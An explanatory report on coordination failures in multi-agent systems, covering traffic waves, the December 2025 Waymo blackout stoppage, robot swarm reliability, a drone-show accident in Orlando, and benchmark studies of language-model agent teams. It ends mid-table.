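One remedy is to let cars exchange messages by radio. A car that relies on its sensors reacts only once the gap has begun to change, but if the car ahead transmits its braking, the follower can brake at almost the same moment. Connected automated cars can drive in a platoon, a row with very small gaps. Gunter and colleagues cite experiments in which connected cruise control achieved string stability, even with human-driven cars in the row. This is designed coordination, and it requires cars to have compatible equipment and interpret each message the same way. According to the same paper, no car on sale in 2019 had such connections.

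The other remedy needs no messages and only a few automated cars. Stern, Cui and colleagues repeated Sugiyama's experiment on a 260-metre ring with 21 or 22 cars, one of which could switch to automatic speed control (*Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles*, 2017). Its main controller held a chosen speed close to the traffic's average and slowed down only when safety required it. The controlled car let a gap open when the car ahead sped up, then used up that gap instead of braking when the car ahead braked. This gave the drivers behind it a steadier car to follow.

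The team tried three versions, each after a wave had formed:

| How the car was driven | Variation in speed | Hard braking | Cars per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controller, speed set from outside | −81% | −99% | +14% |
| Trained human, speed set from outside | −50% | −76% | +10% |
| Controller that estimated the average speed itself | −55% | −74% | −2.5% |

These figures are somewhat generous because they compare the waves with the best period under control. The first controller worked best at 7.5 m/s, the average speed of the traffic. At 8 m/s, the car kept catching up with the others and a wave formed again. The wave also returned soon after a human resumed driving the car.

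Stern and colleagues had told the other drivers to close any gap that opened, so that those drivers would not smooth the traffic themselves. Nobody could overtake on the ring, but on a highway other drivers can move into the gap. Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues (2023), in *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers*, tested the idea on Interstate 24 near Nashville during a trial of 100 automated vehicles. They report that one car driving differently in one of the four lanes reduced the oscillations and the differences in speed among the vehicles around it. They could measure this because a monitoring system covered every vehicle on that stretch of road.

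This method combines design and emergence. Engineers specify how one car drives, and traffic then flows more smoothly because other drivers react to that car in ordinary ways, though they may not know it is there.

### San Francisco, 20 December 2025

Robotaxis can get in one another's way even when they aren't following one another. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. The robotaxi company Waymo had 829 cars working in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m.

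Waymo explained in its first public account, *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), that its cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes a car sends a request to a person at a remote centre to confirm that it may proceed. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the requests came in a spike and a backlog formed.

Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported that Waymo's representative, citing trade secrets, declined to give the number of stalled cars or a timeline at a hearing on 9 January. Three weeks later, Waymo (2026) gave both in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates the passenger service. According to the filing, the cars had no notable trouble until about 5 p.m., when the cars' requests rose well above the usual volume. Cars waiting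 for an answer stood still at junctions. At 5:55 p.m. the company suspended the service and began parking or recalling its cars.

Waymo counted 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer in the area. This was an average of about two stops per car, though several reports misreported the figure as more than 1,500 stalled cars. In more than 96% of the stops, the car resumed driving by itself. Some stops had ordinary causes such as congestion, and Waymo gave no comparison figure for a normal Saturday.

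*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), written with the city's fire, police and emergency departments, lists 42 separate reported incidents with driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stopped Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Others blocked public transport, in one case for 41 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on a single call, mostly on hold.

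The two timelines don't quite match. Firefighters who reached the burning substation at 2:20 p.m. found a Waymo car in the way and had to move it, well before the surge in requests that Waymo describes. Most of the public's reports came between 6 and 8 p.m., after the service had stopped taking passengers, so the suspension had not cleared the streets.

### How a cautious rule became a queue

Asking for confirmation at a confusing junction is a sensible rule for a single car, because a short wait does little harm and driving in at the wrong moment could kill someone. The rule also seems cheap to staff across a fleet as long as the cars need help at different times, because a small team can then serve many cars. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports Waymo's figures of 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars nationwide, or one for about every 43 cars.

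A power cut makes many cars need help at the same time. The waiting line then grows by the difference between two rates:

growth of the queue per minute = requests per minute − number of operators ÷ minutes per request

In an invented example, 20 operators each need half a minute per request, so together they can answer 40 a minute. At 30 requests a minute, most cars get an answer quickly. At 50, the queue grows by 10 cars every minute. After half an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and a car that joins then will wait seven and a half minutes. Demand has risen by two thirds, but the wait has gone from seconds to minutes and keeps getting longer.

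On a road, a waiting car also holds up others, which makes the queue longer. A quarter of the city's 42 reports mention more than one driverless car. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith, a legal scholar who studies automated driving, noticed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis in pictures from that evening. The remedy may be to release certain cars first, which is difficult for a system that treats each car as independent. Smith also speculates that a poor method of sorting the requests could have caused longer delays than the shortage of operators alone.

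The stoppage therefore began as a correlated failure, because all the cars applied the same rule in the same power cut. It became emergent once the waiting cars began to obstruct each other. Each car drove itself but relied on a central human team for confirmation. That team was the weak point, and no test of a single car would include it.

### What Waymo could have known beforehand

A rough calculation would have exposed the risk. The inputs are the number of cars in an area, how often a car at a dark signal requests confirmation, how long an answer takes and how many operators are on duty. Waymo had at least some of this information, because it says the rule had worked in smaller outages. It says it introduced the rule during its early deployment and is now adapting it to the fleet's current size.

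There were also outside warnings. Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage* reports that city officials had documented dozens of cases of driverless cars obstructing traffic before Waymo received its commercial approval in August 2023. Smith and a co-author had called for emergency plans that account for remote assistants being overwhelmed. According to SFMTA, dispatchers made five calls and spent 38 minutes on Waymo's hotline during another emergency on 8 June 2025 without getting an effective response.

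An exercise with the whole fleet might have revealed other problems that the calculation would have missed. Cars blocked one another, and the hotline and the confirmation service were overloaded at the same time. Waymo had also begun returning cars to its depot at about 3 p.m. because its own premises had lost power. The city wants regulators to require robotaxi companies to prepare emergency plans and rehearse them with public agencies, in tabletop exercises and, where necessary, on the road. It also wants requirements to increase with fleet size.

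No single car caused the stoppage, as each followed its instructions and removing any one would have changed little. A more plausible cause is the company's decision to keep a rule from its early days as the fleet grew, without enough operators for a surge or an automatic alarm when one began. Responsibility is easier to assign here than in a highway traffic wave, because one company wrote the software, ran the cars and employed or hired the operators. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo's manager for incident response accepted "full responsibility for the communication gaps", which is narrower than accepting responsibility for the stops.

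Outsiders cannot check this explanation as thoroughly as the BFU could reconstruct the Überlingen collision. The city did not know where the cars had stopped or for how long, because Waymo treats that information as confidential. According to the city's transport authority, SFCTA, the company again declined at the March hearing to reveal how long its cars had obstructed traffic. City records are also incomplete because staff prioritised the emergency over record-keeping.

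Waymo has since added an alarm for sudden rises in requests for human checks and a way to mark an area as blacked out, so that cars there send fewer requests. Both changes handle the outage across the whole fleet. They also make the original rule less cautious, so the cars now have to be right more often without a human check.

In August 2026, the California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) approved Waymo's expansion into more parts of the state. Commission staff had first asked Waymo to describe how it protects riders during major disruptions. San Diego's transit agency had objected that stalled cars could block its buses and trolleys, citing the December power cut. Staff ruled the objection out of scope because the Department of Motor Vehicles decides whether the cars can operate safely on public roads.

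### Other fleet stoppages in 2026

In the largest comparable event, on 31 March 2026, Apollo Go robotaxis, run by the technology company Baidu, stopped in the middle of roads across Wuhan, China. Police received the first reports at 8:57 p.m., according to Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). Reuters (2026) reported that a traffic officer put the number of stopped cars at 100 or more. Police said that nobody was injured, but some passengers were stuck for hours. Wang (2026), in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, mentions videos of stopped cars that other vehicles had hit from behind.

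The police blamed a suspected "system failure", which does not identify a mechanism, and the cause was still under investigation the next day. If a service that all the cars depend on broke down, calculating queues would not have helped. A useful test would have been to switch off that service deliberately, with many cars on closed roads, and see where they stopped. Smith raised the possibility of a similar shared failure in San Francisco, where a loss of wireless communication would have cut Waymo's cars off from remote help.

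Waymo had further trouble in San Francisco on 4 July, when cars ran out of charge and blocked traffic during the Independence Day celebrations. *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (Popa, 2026) reports Waymo's explanation that crowds and unplanned road closures had delayed the cars and that some ran flat while idling. A battery that is sufficient for one delayed car may not be sufficient when a fleet is stuck in the same gridlock, because each flat car delays the rest.

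Waymo paused its Bay Area service on 18 November after several cars got stuck on flooded streets and caused traffic jams (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). Waymo said that this time it had tracked the storm and reduced the number of cars in advance (The Machine Record, 2026, *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*). Having fewer cars on the road limits how many can fail together, even if each car handles flooded streets no better than before.

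## Robot swarms that organise themselves, and drones that follow a script

Traffic waves are emergent behaviour that nobody wants. Engineers who build robot swarms try to produce emergent behaviour on purpose, so that the group can do a job no single robot could. A drone light show follows a script, though it can look similar from the ground.

### How ten robots find a beacon

Bjerknes and Winfield (2013), in *On Fault Tolerance and Scalability of Swarm Robotic Systems*, studied a swarm (their word) of ten e-pucks, which are small wheeled robots. The group had to stay together and move towards an infrared beacon, but no robot could tell where the beacon was. Each had a sensor that registered only whether the beacon's light reached it. Every robot followed the same rules:

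- If another robot comes too close, turn away.
- If 2.5 seconds pass without such a turn, head for the centre of the group. The robots flash infrared light 80 times a second, and each one estimates the centre from which of its sensors pick up the flashing.
- In the beacon's light, keep slightly more distance from other robots than in the shadow.

The first two rules hold the group together. A robot that hasn't had to avoid another for a while has probably drifted outwards, so it turns back. When it gets close to another robot, it turns away again.

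The last rule makes the group travel. Robots on the side facing the beacon block the light from those behind them. A lit robot therefore has most of its neighbours behind it. It turns away from them sooner than they turn away from it, so on average it moves towards the beacon. The others follow because the centre of the group has moved. The ten robots advanced about 12.4 centimetres a minute.

In the trials, the movement required at least five robots. A single robot has no neighbours to turn away from. The movement is therefore emergent by Altmann and colleagues' test, though the engineers chose the distances to produce it.

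### Does safety in numbers hold?

A common argument for swarms is that they tolerate faults without special effort, because the robots are identical and none is essential. Winfield and Nembrini, in *Safety in Numbers* (2006), pointed out that researchers often asserted this but seldom backed it with analysis. In its simplest form, the argument amounts to a formula:

R = 1 − pⁿ

R is the reliability of the swarm (the probability that it works), p is the probability that a robot fails, and n is the number of robots. Even if each robot had a 50% chance of failing, a swarm of ten would have a reliability of 99.9%. But the formula treats the swarm as working as long as one robot works, and a single e-puck cannot find the beacon.

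Bjerknes and Winfield therefore used a k-out-of-n model, in which the swarm works as long as at least k of its n robots do:

R = Σ C(n, i) rⁱ (1 − r)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = k to i = n

r = e^(−t/M)

Here r is the probability that a given robot still works after time t, and M is its mean time before failure. C(n, i) is the number of ways to pick i robots out of n, so each term of the sum is the probability that exactly i robots still work.

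Nobody had systematic failure data for e-pucks, so they took M to be eight hours, a figure from a study that followed 13 robots from three manufacturers for two years. With k = 5 and n = 10, the formula gives a reliability of more than 99% after 100 minutes, 92% after 200 and 71% after 300. The swarm would cover only about 12 metres in the first 100 minutes.

### The robot that fails halfway

The k-out-of-n formula assumes that a failed robot drops out. This is roughly true of a robot that loses all power, because it becomes an obstacle and the others steer round it. But a robot that loses only its motors goes on flashing, so its neighbours still turn towards it as part of the group, and it holds them back.

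Bjerknes and Winfield deliberately caused both kinds of fault, with ten runs of each. They measured the time from the failure until the last robot in the moving group got clear of the broken one. They call this process "self-repair", although the group leaves the broken robot behind without repairing it.

| Fault | Mean time to get clear |
|---|---|
| None (time to leave a point behind at normal speed) | 328 s |
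| One robot completely dead | 387 s |
| Two robots completely dead | 453 s |
| One robot with only its motors dead | 879 s |
| Two robots with only their motors dead | 1,279 s, and the swarm reached the beacon in only 6 of 10 runs |

A single robot with failed motors delayed the group more than two completely failed robots did. When two robots had failed motors, the swarm broke down entirely in four runs, and in the others up to three working robots stayed behind with the broken ones. The times also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 417 seconds when one robot's motors had failed.

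Winfield and Nembrini had already seen the effect with an earlier set of rules, according to the survey *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (2018). Winfield worked on both studies and the two sets of rules are related, so the anchor could be weaker in swarms based on other principles. Still, one clear counterexample refutes the general claim that swarms are robust by nature.

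The fault would also be hard to trace in the field, because the trapped robots' logs would record only that they had correctly turned towards a neighbour. Bjerknes and Winfield knew which robot had failed because they had disabled it, and they tracked the robots with an external system that followed reflective markers.

### Why more robots can mean less reliability

Suppose each robot has a 2% chance of a motor fault during a job, independently of the others. The chance that no robot has a fault is about 82% (0.98¹⁰) for 10 robots and about 13% (0.98¹⁰⁰) for 100. A large swarm should therefore have at least one faulty robot acting as an anchor on most jobs.

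A few failed robots need not stop the swarm. Bjerknes and Winfield cautiously estimated from their trials that the swarm copes if no more than 10% of its robots have failed. At a 2% fault rate, a swarm of 100 would almost never have more than ten failed robots. On this count alone, the larger swarm would be safer than the small one.

What reverses the result is the time that the swarm needs to get clear. A larger swarm is wider, with a diameter that grows as √n, and it is slower, with a speed that falls as 1/√n. On average it must travel half its diameter to leave a failed robot behind:

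time to get clear = ½D√n ÷ (C/√n) = (D/2C) × n

D and C are constants for the density and speed of the swarm. The time is proportional to the number of robots, and the measured 879 seconds for ten robots is 87.9 seconds per robot. At that rate, forty robots would need almost an hour and a hundred would need nearly two and a half hours, while more robots wear out.

Bjerknes and Winfield put these times into the k-out-of-n formula, with k at 90% of the swarm. They estimated reliability at about 0.9 for 20 robots and 0.5 for 40. Beyond a certain size, robots fail faster than the swarm can leave them behind, so the swarm stops moving. If the robots' mean time before failure rises from 8 to 24 hours, a swarm can have 70 robots instead of 20 with the same reliability of 0.9.

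These sizes are extrapolated from reliability trials with ten robots, and the calculation treats every failure as the worst kind. The argument also concerns tasks where the robots need one another. If each robot can do the whole job alone, as in clearing litter from a field, extra robots add more of the redundancy that the simple formula predicts. The rising time to get clear is better supported than any particular limit on size.

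### Finding the faulty robot

A swarm can also improve its odds if its members detect and deal with faulty robots. Bjerknes and Winfield cite a scheme by Christensen and colleagues, modelled on fireflies that flash in step, in which working robots can detect failed ones and drag them away. A partly failed robot is harder to detect, and might pass such a check if it still flashes normally.

More recent work aims to deal with faults before they cause failures. Many faults develop gradually, and *Anticipating Degradation* (2025) describes a swarm that resolves them before they hinder its work. This did as well as or better than reacting to failures in almost all the cases tested. *Proactive-reactive detection and mitigation of intermittent faults in robot swarms* (2025) addresses faults that come and go, which a single check can easily miss.

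Another approach gives the swarm a temporary hierarchy. In *Self-organizing Nervous Systems for Robot Swarms* (2024), the robots organise themselves under a "brain" robot, and if it fails, another robot immediately replaces it. The researchers demonstrated this with real robots, then simulated a swarm of 65 in which robots failed at random. In all trials, the remaining robots reorganised themselves and returned to a small error. This approach combines the two kinds of coordination, because engineers specify how a hierarchy forms and who replaces whom, while the robots work out among themselves which robot fills each place.

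Most of the evidence on self-organising swarms still comes from laboratories and simulations. *Anticipating Degradation* reports growing interest from many sectors but also a significant barrier to deployment.

### Predicting a swarm by counting

Engineers often predict a swarm's behaviour by counting how many robots are doing each activity instead of tracking each robot. *Formal Verification of Probabilistic Swarm Behaviours* (Konur, Dixon and Fisher, 2010) applies this method to a swarm that collects "food" and brings it to a nest. At any moment, a robot is searching, grabbing an item, carrying it home, returning empty-handed or resting. Fixed probabilities and time limits determine when it moves from one activity to the next.

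If 20 robots are searching and each has a 10% chance of finding food in the next second, the equations move two of them from searching to grabbing. Repeating this for every activity gives the future of the whole group, including its energy:

E(t + 1) = E(t) + 250d − 50(s + g) − 2r − 4h

E(t) is the swarm's energy after t seconds. The letters d, s, g, r and h stand for the numbers of robots completing a delivery, searching, grabbing, resting and heading home without food. An item adds 250 units, and a second of searching uses 50. In simulations with 100 robots, the swarm lost energy when the chance of finding food was below about 0.5 per second and gained energy when it was above. An operator can use this kind of threshold, much like the critical density of a road.

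Konur and colleagues then turned to probabilistic model checking, in which a program works through every possible run of a model and calculates the probability that a stated property holds. PRISM, the program they used, could handle models with up to about 10¹⁰ states. A hundred robots with five possible activities each have 5¹⁰⁰ combinations, or about 8 × 10⁶⁹. Counting only how many robots are doing each activity reduces this to about 4.6 million, before adding timers and energy levels.

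For swarms of 100 to 500 robots and all probabilities of finding food from 0 to 1, PRISM calculated a probability of 0.59 that the swarm would have at least its starting energy from 2,000 seconds onwards. Because the counting equations involve little randomness within a run, this figure is best read as the share of conditions under which the swarm meets that requirement, not as the odds for a particular swarm. In another version, where robots returned to searching more readily when deliveries were going well, PRISM calculated a probability of 0.99 that at least ten robots would be searching at any time after 2,000 seconds.

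Such results cover every run of the model, but the model is heavily simplified. It does not represent the robots' positions, it assumes that all robots are identical, and it rounds fractions of a robot to the nearest whole one. Because it moves the expected share of robots at each step, it also misses streaks of bad luck. Konur and colleagues also left out avoidance, the time robots spend getting out of one another's way. The model could not represent an anchoring robot, because that robot's effect depends on where it stands and which robots turn towards it.

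### Checking robots one by one

*Towards Temporal Verification of Swarm Robotic Systems* (Dixon, Winfield and colleagues, 2012) keeps the individual robots and their positions in its model of the alpha algorithm, a simpler ancestor of the beacon rules. Each robot drives forward and regularly sends a radio message to check which others are in range. If fewer than a set number reply, it turns round. When enough reply again, it turns in a random direction so that the robots don't bunch together.

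The researchers wanted to prove that every robot eventually regains contact with the group. A model checker either confirms such a property for all runs of the model or returns a run that violates it. In the second case, the engineers have to decide whether the robots' rules are wrong or the model is too crude.

To make this feasible, they put the robots on a square grid whose edges wrap round, so a robot that leaves on the right reappears on the left. A robot can face only four ways and, in the first version, detects others only in the eight squares around it. Even so, the number of combinations grows so fast that they had to start with small grids and few robots.

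*Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* points out that a property proved for n robots may not hold with one robot more or fewer. This is a practical concern, since the beacon swarm works with five robots but not with three. An engineer can therefore model many robots without their positions, or a few robots with them, but neither model covers a large swarm in a real room.

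### A safety case for a robot cloakroom

Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues (2023) tried to combine such partial evidence in AERoS, a process for assuring the safety of emergent behaviour that they adapted from guidance on machine learning. They point out that existing standards for service and industrial robots cover individual robots but not how a group of them may behave.

The example swarm stores and returns jackets at public events with 50 to 10,000 visitors. Developers first define the system and its hazards, such as robots blocking an important passage. They then write safety requirements for the whole swarm, specify the data and tests, design the robots' rules, verify the resulting behaviour and test it in realistic conditions. If they find a problem at any stage, they may return to an earlier one. At each stage, they also write an argument linking the evidence to a safety claim, and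 together these arguments form the safety case.

The example requirements are concrete enough to fail:

- The swarm has less than one collision a day at more than 0.5 metres per second when nothing is faulty.
- Less than 10% of the robots stand still outside the delivery site at any time.
- If half the robots lose half their wheel motors, the number standing still rises by less than 10%.
- Robots travel at less than 0.25 metres per second within 3 metres of a visitor.
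- Fewer than five robots ask trained staff for help at the same time.

The requirement about wheel motors addresses the kind of partial fault that held the e-pucks in place, and the one about staff addresses the overload that stranded Waymo's cars. Abeywickrama and colleagues also match methods to requirements, recommending simulation or physical trials for a faulty wheel, whose mechanics are hard to model formally, and probabilistic models for how long robots stand still.

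Some numerical requirements are impractical to check. One requires that fast collisions rise by less than 0.1% when 10% of the swarm loses communication. From a baseline below one collision a day, that is less than one extra collision in a thousand days. No physical trial could detect such a small increase, and a simulation would have to run for a very long time and model rare events accurately.

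Developers who follow AERoS must write down the hazards, turn them into requirements for the group and produce evidence for each, but they may still miss some hazards. The published evidence is also thin so far. One safety engineer reviewed the requirements, and the team validated nearly all of them in a simulation of a laboratory space 4 metres by 4 metres, much smaller than a cloakroom for thousands of people. The paper contains no worked example of the full process and excludes robots that learn. Abeywickrama and colleagues do expect a gap between tests and everyday use, and they require developers to log the differences they anticipate.

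AERoS includes a diagram of a fault passing from one robot to its neighbours and then to the whole swarm, but warns that real sequences are hard to separate into events and causes. A follow-up, *Autonomous Robotic Swarms* (2024), uses requirements based on AERoS and checks whether several kinds of evidence agree. It criticises earlier models that describe swarms at several levels for not using data from simulations.

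### Orlando, 21 December 2024

Drone light shows avoid most of these prediction problems because the drones' movements don't depend on interaction between them. Before the show, software assigns each drone a path that starts from its place in a grid on the ground. If every drone starts where the plan assumes and keeps to its path, the designer knows where all of them will be at every second.

At about 6:30 p.m. on 21 December 2024, Sky Elements launched a holiday drone show over Lake Eola in Orlando, Florida. It had laid out 500 drones, each weighing about a kilogram. The NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* calls them a swarm, although they followed a script. They were meant to rise in even layers but did not. As they moved to form their first picture, some collided and fell, and one flew towards the audience. A drone hit a seven-year-old boy in the face and chest and seriously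 injured him.

The NTSB's final report traces the collisions to a few wrong numbers, according to a news report for the television station WFTV (Jordan, 2026). Someone had entered a centre point for the show about 5 metres from the intended one, so the software assigned drones to the wrong flight paths, and several crossed during takeoff. The heading was also wrong by about 7 degrees, which brought the show about 18 metres closer to the spectators. The effect of a heading error grows with distance, and a turn of 7 degrees moves a point 150 metres from the pivot by about 18 metres.

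The investigators found two more errors. When the crew adjusted the show's centre, two of the 500 drones did not receive the update. Twelve days earlier, the company had reduced the buffer of its geofence, the electronic boundary around the show, from 5 metres to 1 metre, but the pilot's laptop still had the old value. This reduced the safety area between the drones and the crowd.

### What the script made easy, and what it ruled out

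The plan made this precise attribution possible, because each drone had a correct path and investigators could compare where it was with where it should have been. The drones also recorded their flights on memory cards. The NTSB did not travel to the scene, and the operator sent its laboratory the cards from the roughly 42 affected drones it had recovered. Police recovered another drone, and five were lost, probably in the lake.

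The explanation also became more specific during the investigation. According to the preliminary report, the crew had not sent the file with the final flight paths, and the show's centre was not fully aligned. The final report gives the probable cause as the pilot's failure to place the show's centre over the actual launch site. This passes the test of a good attribution because correcting the centre would have put the drones back on their proper paths.

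It explains less fully why the error reached the launch. Sky Elements had no formal process for a second person to check the critical settings, and the NTSB links this gap to the wrong centre, the heading, the missed updates and the geofence. The crew was also short of time. About five drones had not accepted their launch data, and the crew got all 500 onto the network only about five minutes before the show. They then restarted the whole fleet and removed two drones that still were not ready. Four undetected errors in one evening suggest that the company's procedures mattered at least as much as one pilot's mistake.

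Existing methods would have been enough to test the group before launch. Software could compare each drone's measured position with the start of its assigned path and block the launch if they differ by several metres. Sky Elements' own remedies rely on people: it told the NTSB that it had added setup time, a check by a chief pilot or second-in-command before launch, and more training.

The plan could not adapt once the drones were in the air. Nothing in the sequence the investigators describe made a drone give way when another crossed its path. The pilot let the show continue because he judged that pausing it and recovering the drones in mid-air would be more dangerous. The remaining drones finished the performance and landed safely.

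The same rigidity can keep a fault from spreading. The UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB, 2025) investigated a drone of the same model that climbed out of its formation to 196 metres, beyond its geofence. Its motors then cut out automatically, and it landed in a hedge 50 metres outside the area the operator had kept clear. The likely cause was vibration, possibly from a worn motor, which corrupted the drone's position and altitude estimates. If the other drones had been programmed to follow their neighbours, the fault might have drawn some of them off course too. Drones on fixed paths don't respond to a neighbour's movements, although a stray drone can still hit them.

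Fixed plans also make it easier to say in advance who is responsible for the group. The FAA suspended a remote pilot's licence for several safety violations at the Orlando show. The FAA's *Certificate of Waiver Number 107W-2026-01352* (2026), a permit for another operator's light shows, allows one remote pilot to fly up to 600 drones. It also names a "Responsible Person", who must keep a current list of the drones in use.

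## Language-model teams with assigned and self-chosen roles

A team of language models falls between scripted drones and self-organising robots. Its designer usually fixes which agents can write to which, but the agents compose the messages themselves and often decide how to divide the work. Researchers have compared such designs in controlled experiments, mostly by how well the teams do office work, research and programming.

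### How the teams are built

Kim and Liu (2026), in *Towards a science of scaling agent systems*, a post on Google Research's blog, describe four common structures:

- Independent: several agents work in parallel without contact, and a final step merges their results.
- Centralised: an orchestrator gives sub-tasks to workers and combines what they return.
- Decentralised: the agents write to one another directly and try to agree.
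- Hybrid: an orchestrator directs the workers, who can also write to one another.

Engineers design the lines of communication in all four, but often not the division of labour. In a centralised team, an engineer assigns the orchestrator to split up the task, but the orchestrator is itself a language model and determines the split during the run. The same team may therefore divide the same task differently the next time.

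### One budget, five structures

In *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) compared these four structures with a single agent. They tested 260 combinations of model, structure and benchmark, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The six benchmarks, or standard sets of tasks, covered financial analysis, web research, crafting objects in Minecraft, office work, fixing software bugs and running computers from the command line. An earlier version, the December 2025 preprint *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, covered 180 combinations on four benchmarks.

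The instructions, tools and total computing budget stayed the same throughout. A team of three therefore had to share the budget that a single agent had to itself, and its messages used up part of it. This is a stricter test than giving each added agent its own budget.

The revised preprint gives these averages over all six benchmarks, where a turn is one step of reasoning and response:

| Structure | Share of tasks solved | Turns per task |
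|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 7.2 |
| Independent | 37.0% | 11.4 |
| Decentralised | 47.7% | 26.1 |
| Centralised | 46.3% | 27.7 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 44.3 |

The averages cover tasks with very different results. In financial analysis, a single agent scored 0.349 and a centralised team 0.631, because one worker could study the news while others read company filings. In Minecraft, the single agent scored 0.568 and the teams between 0.170 and 0.346. A single agent crafted a stone wall by looking up the recipe and placing six blocks. In a centralised team of three workers, only one did necessary work, while another researched the recipe and the other checked an inventory that everyone could already see.

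The best predictor of whether a team would help was how well one agent did alone. Once a single agent solved about 45% of a benchmark's tasks, adding more agents rarely improved the result. Kim and colleagues checked this threshold on software and command-line benchmarks and report that it held for 15 of 16 pairs of model and benchmark (94%), though each pair was measured on only 20 tasks. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* similarly reports that the best coding agents lose nearly half their capability when two of them share the work.

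The journal version makes weaker claims than the first preprint, now calling the threshold a practical selection rule rather than a universal principle. The equation that predicts a team's success explains 37% of the variation in data not used to fit it, down from 51% in the preprint. One of the preprint's main effects, a growing penalty for teams on tasks with many tools, is no longer statistically reliable once the analysis accounts for correlation between results from the same benchmark.

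The equation still picks the best structure for 87% of the held-out combinations, but these come from the same benchmarks as the data used to fit it. When Kim and colleagues tested three newer models on the web-research benchmark, the equation wrongly predicted for all three that the hybrid team would do best.

### What became of the seventeenfold amplification

Error amplification is how much mistakes grow as work passes through a team. In the first preprint, it was 17.2 for independent agents and 4.4 for centralised teams. Kim and Liu presented these numbers under the heading "Architecture as a safety feature" and described them as the rate at which one agent's mistake carries through to the final result.

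The numbers can't be ratios of failure rates. A single agent failed 53.4% of the tasks, so even a team that failed every task would have a ratio of only 1.87. The revised preprint separates two measures. The first is the ratio of failures:

task-level amplification = share of tasks the team fails ÷ share a single agent fails

Kim and colleagues put it at about 1.1 to 1.3. The averages in the table above give 1.18 for independent agents and 1.01 for centralised teams.

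The revised preprint keeps the figures of 17.2 and 4.4 but now calls the measure trace-level amplification. It defines this as the extra work caused by coordination failures, estimated from the agents' logs. That definition fits the independent agents badly, because they don't coordinate, the paper records no coordination failures for them, and they took only 58% more turns than a single agent.

Kim and colleagues also used only one trace-level number per structure and applied it to every benchmark, so a statistical analysis can hardly separate its effect from anything else that distinguishes the five structures. On its own, the number did not predict success (p = 0.66). A narrower pattern did hold up: amplification did more harm where a single agent was already good at the task. The abstract of the journal version reports this pattern and leaves out both figures. Neither is good evidence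 that independent agents make seventeen times as many mistakes.

Even the weaker claim, that uncoordinated copies do worse than one agent, depends on the model. On web research, independent copies of GPT-5.2 scored 22% lower than a single agent, while copies of Gemini 3.0 Pro scored 11% higher.

### Why a check contains errors, and when it doesn't

The idea behind the measure is still sound. Suppose each of n workers makes a mistake in its part of a report with probability e, and a reviewer catches a share c of the mistakes. If the mistakes are independent, then

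P(the report contains a mistake) = 1 − (1 − e(1 − c))ⁿ

If three workers each have a 10% chance of making a mistake, an unchecked report contains at least one mistake 27% of the time. A reviewer who catches 70% of mistakes reduces this to about 9%.

In Kim and colleagues' independent teams, c was zero by design because the final step joined the agents' answers without comparing them or taking a vote. If the three agents had answered the same question and made independent mistakes at the same 10% rate, a majority vote would have been wrong only 2.8% of the time. The independent agents therefore did poorly partly because of how the researchers merged their answers.

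Real checks were less effective than the invented one. In the revised preprint, teams with an orchestrator or a discussion made on average 22.7% fewer factual errors than a single agent, and 31.4% fewer in financial analysis, where numbers are easy to verify. Orchestrators were best at restoring facts that a worker had left out. Coordination also introduced mistakes, such as misread messages and conflicting assignments, at a rate of 1.8% in centralised teams and 12.4% in hybrid ones. If the reviewer runs on the same model as the workers, correlated failure can also lower c.

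In *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams*, Agachan, van Duijn and Zohrehvand (2026) tested the effect of letting a manager agent send work back for revision. Five agents wrote reports on 43 laptops from product data and customer reviews. They wrote each report twice, with the same roles, models and data. In one version the manager could send work back up to twice, and in the other it could only comment.

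The teams without this power scored slightly higher on usefulness (4.72 against 4.62 on a five-point scale), and the teams with it used about 50% more text. The two kinds of team produced indistinguishable first drafts. When ordered to revise, the writer typically kept 88% of the draft and added words such as "may" and "could". Both kinds of team copied the technical specifications almost perfectly. These were the only part that could be checked against a source, and the manager had almost nothing to correct in them.

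Agachan and colleagues conclude that a manager's authority helps when the manager can verify something and does harm when it can only give an opinion. The claim that it helps is an inference, because they never tested a task on which verification would have helped, but it fits the large gain that Kim and colleagues found for numerical work. In a different setting, Anthropic found that an assigned hierarchy made little difference.

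### A fixed order with free choice of roles

Dochkina (2026), in *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles*, asked how much freedom a team should have. The agents worked on invented business problems, such as planning a company's move to a stricter computer-security system. Four protocols ranged from central assignment to full autonomy:

| Protocol | Who chooses the roles | What an agent sees first | Pilot score | Final score |
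|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | One agent, for everyone | Its assignment | 0.640 | 0.767 |
| Sequential | Each agent, in a fixed order | The finished work of all earlier agents | 0.724 | 0.875 |
| Broadcast | Each agent, after a round of announcements | What the others intend to do | 0.510 | – |
| Shared | Each agent, all at once | Roles taken in earlier tasks | 0.503 | – |

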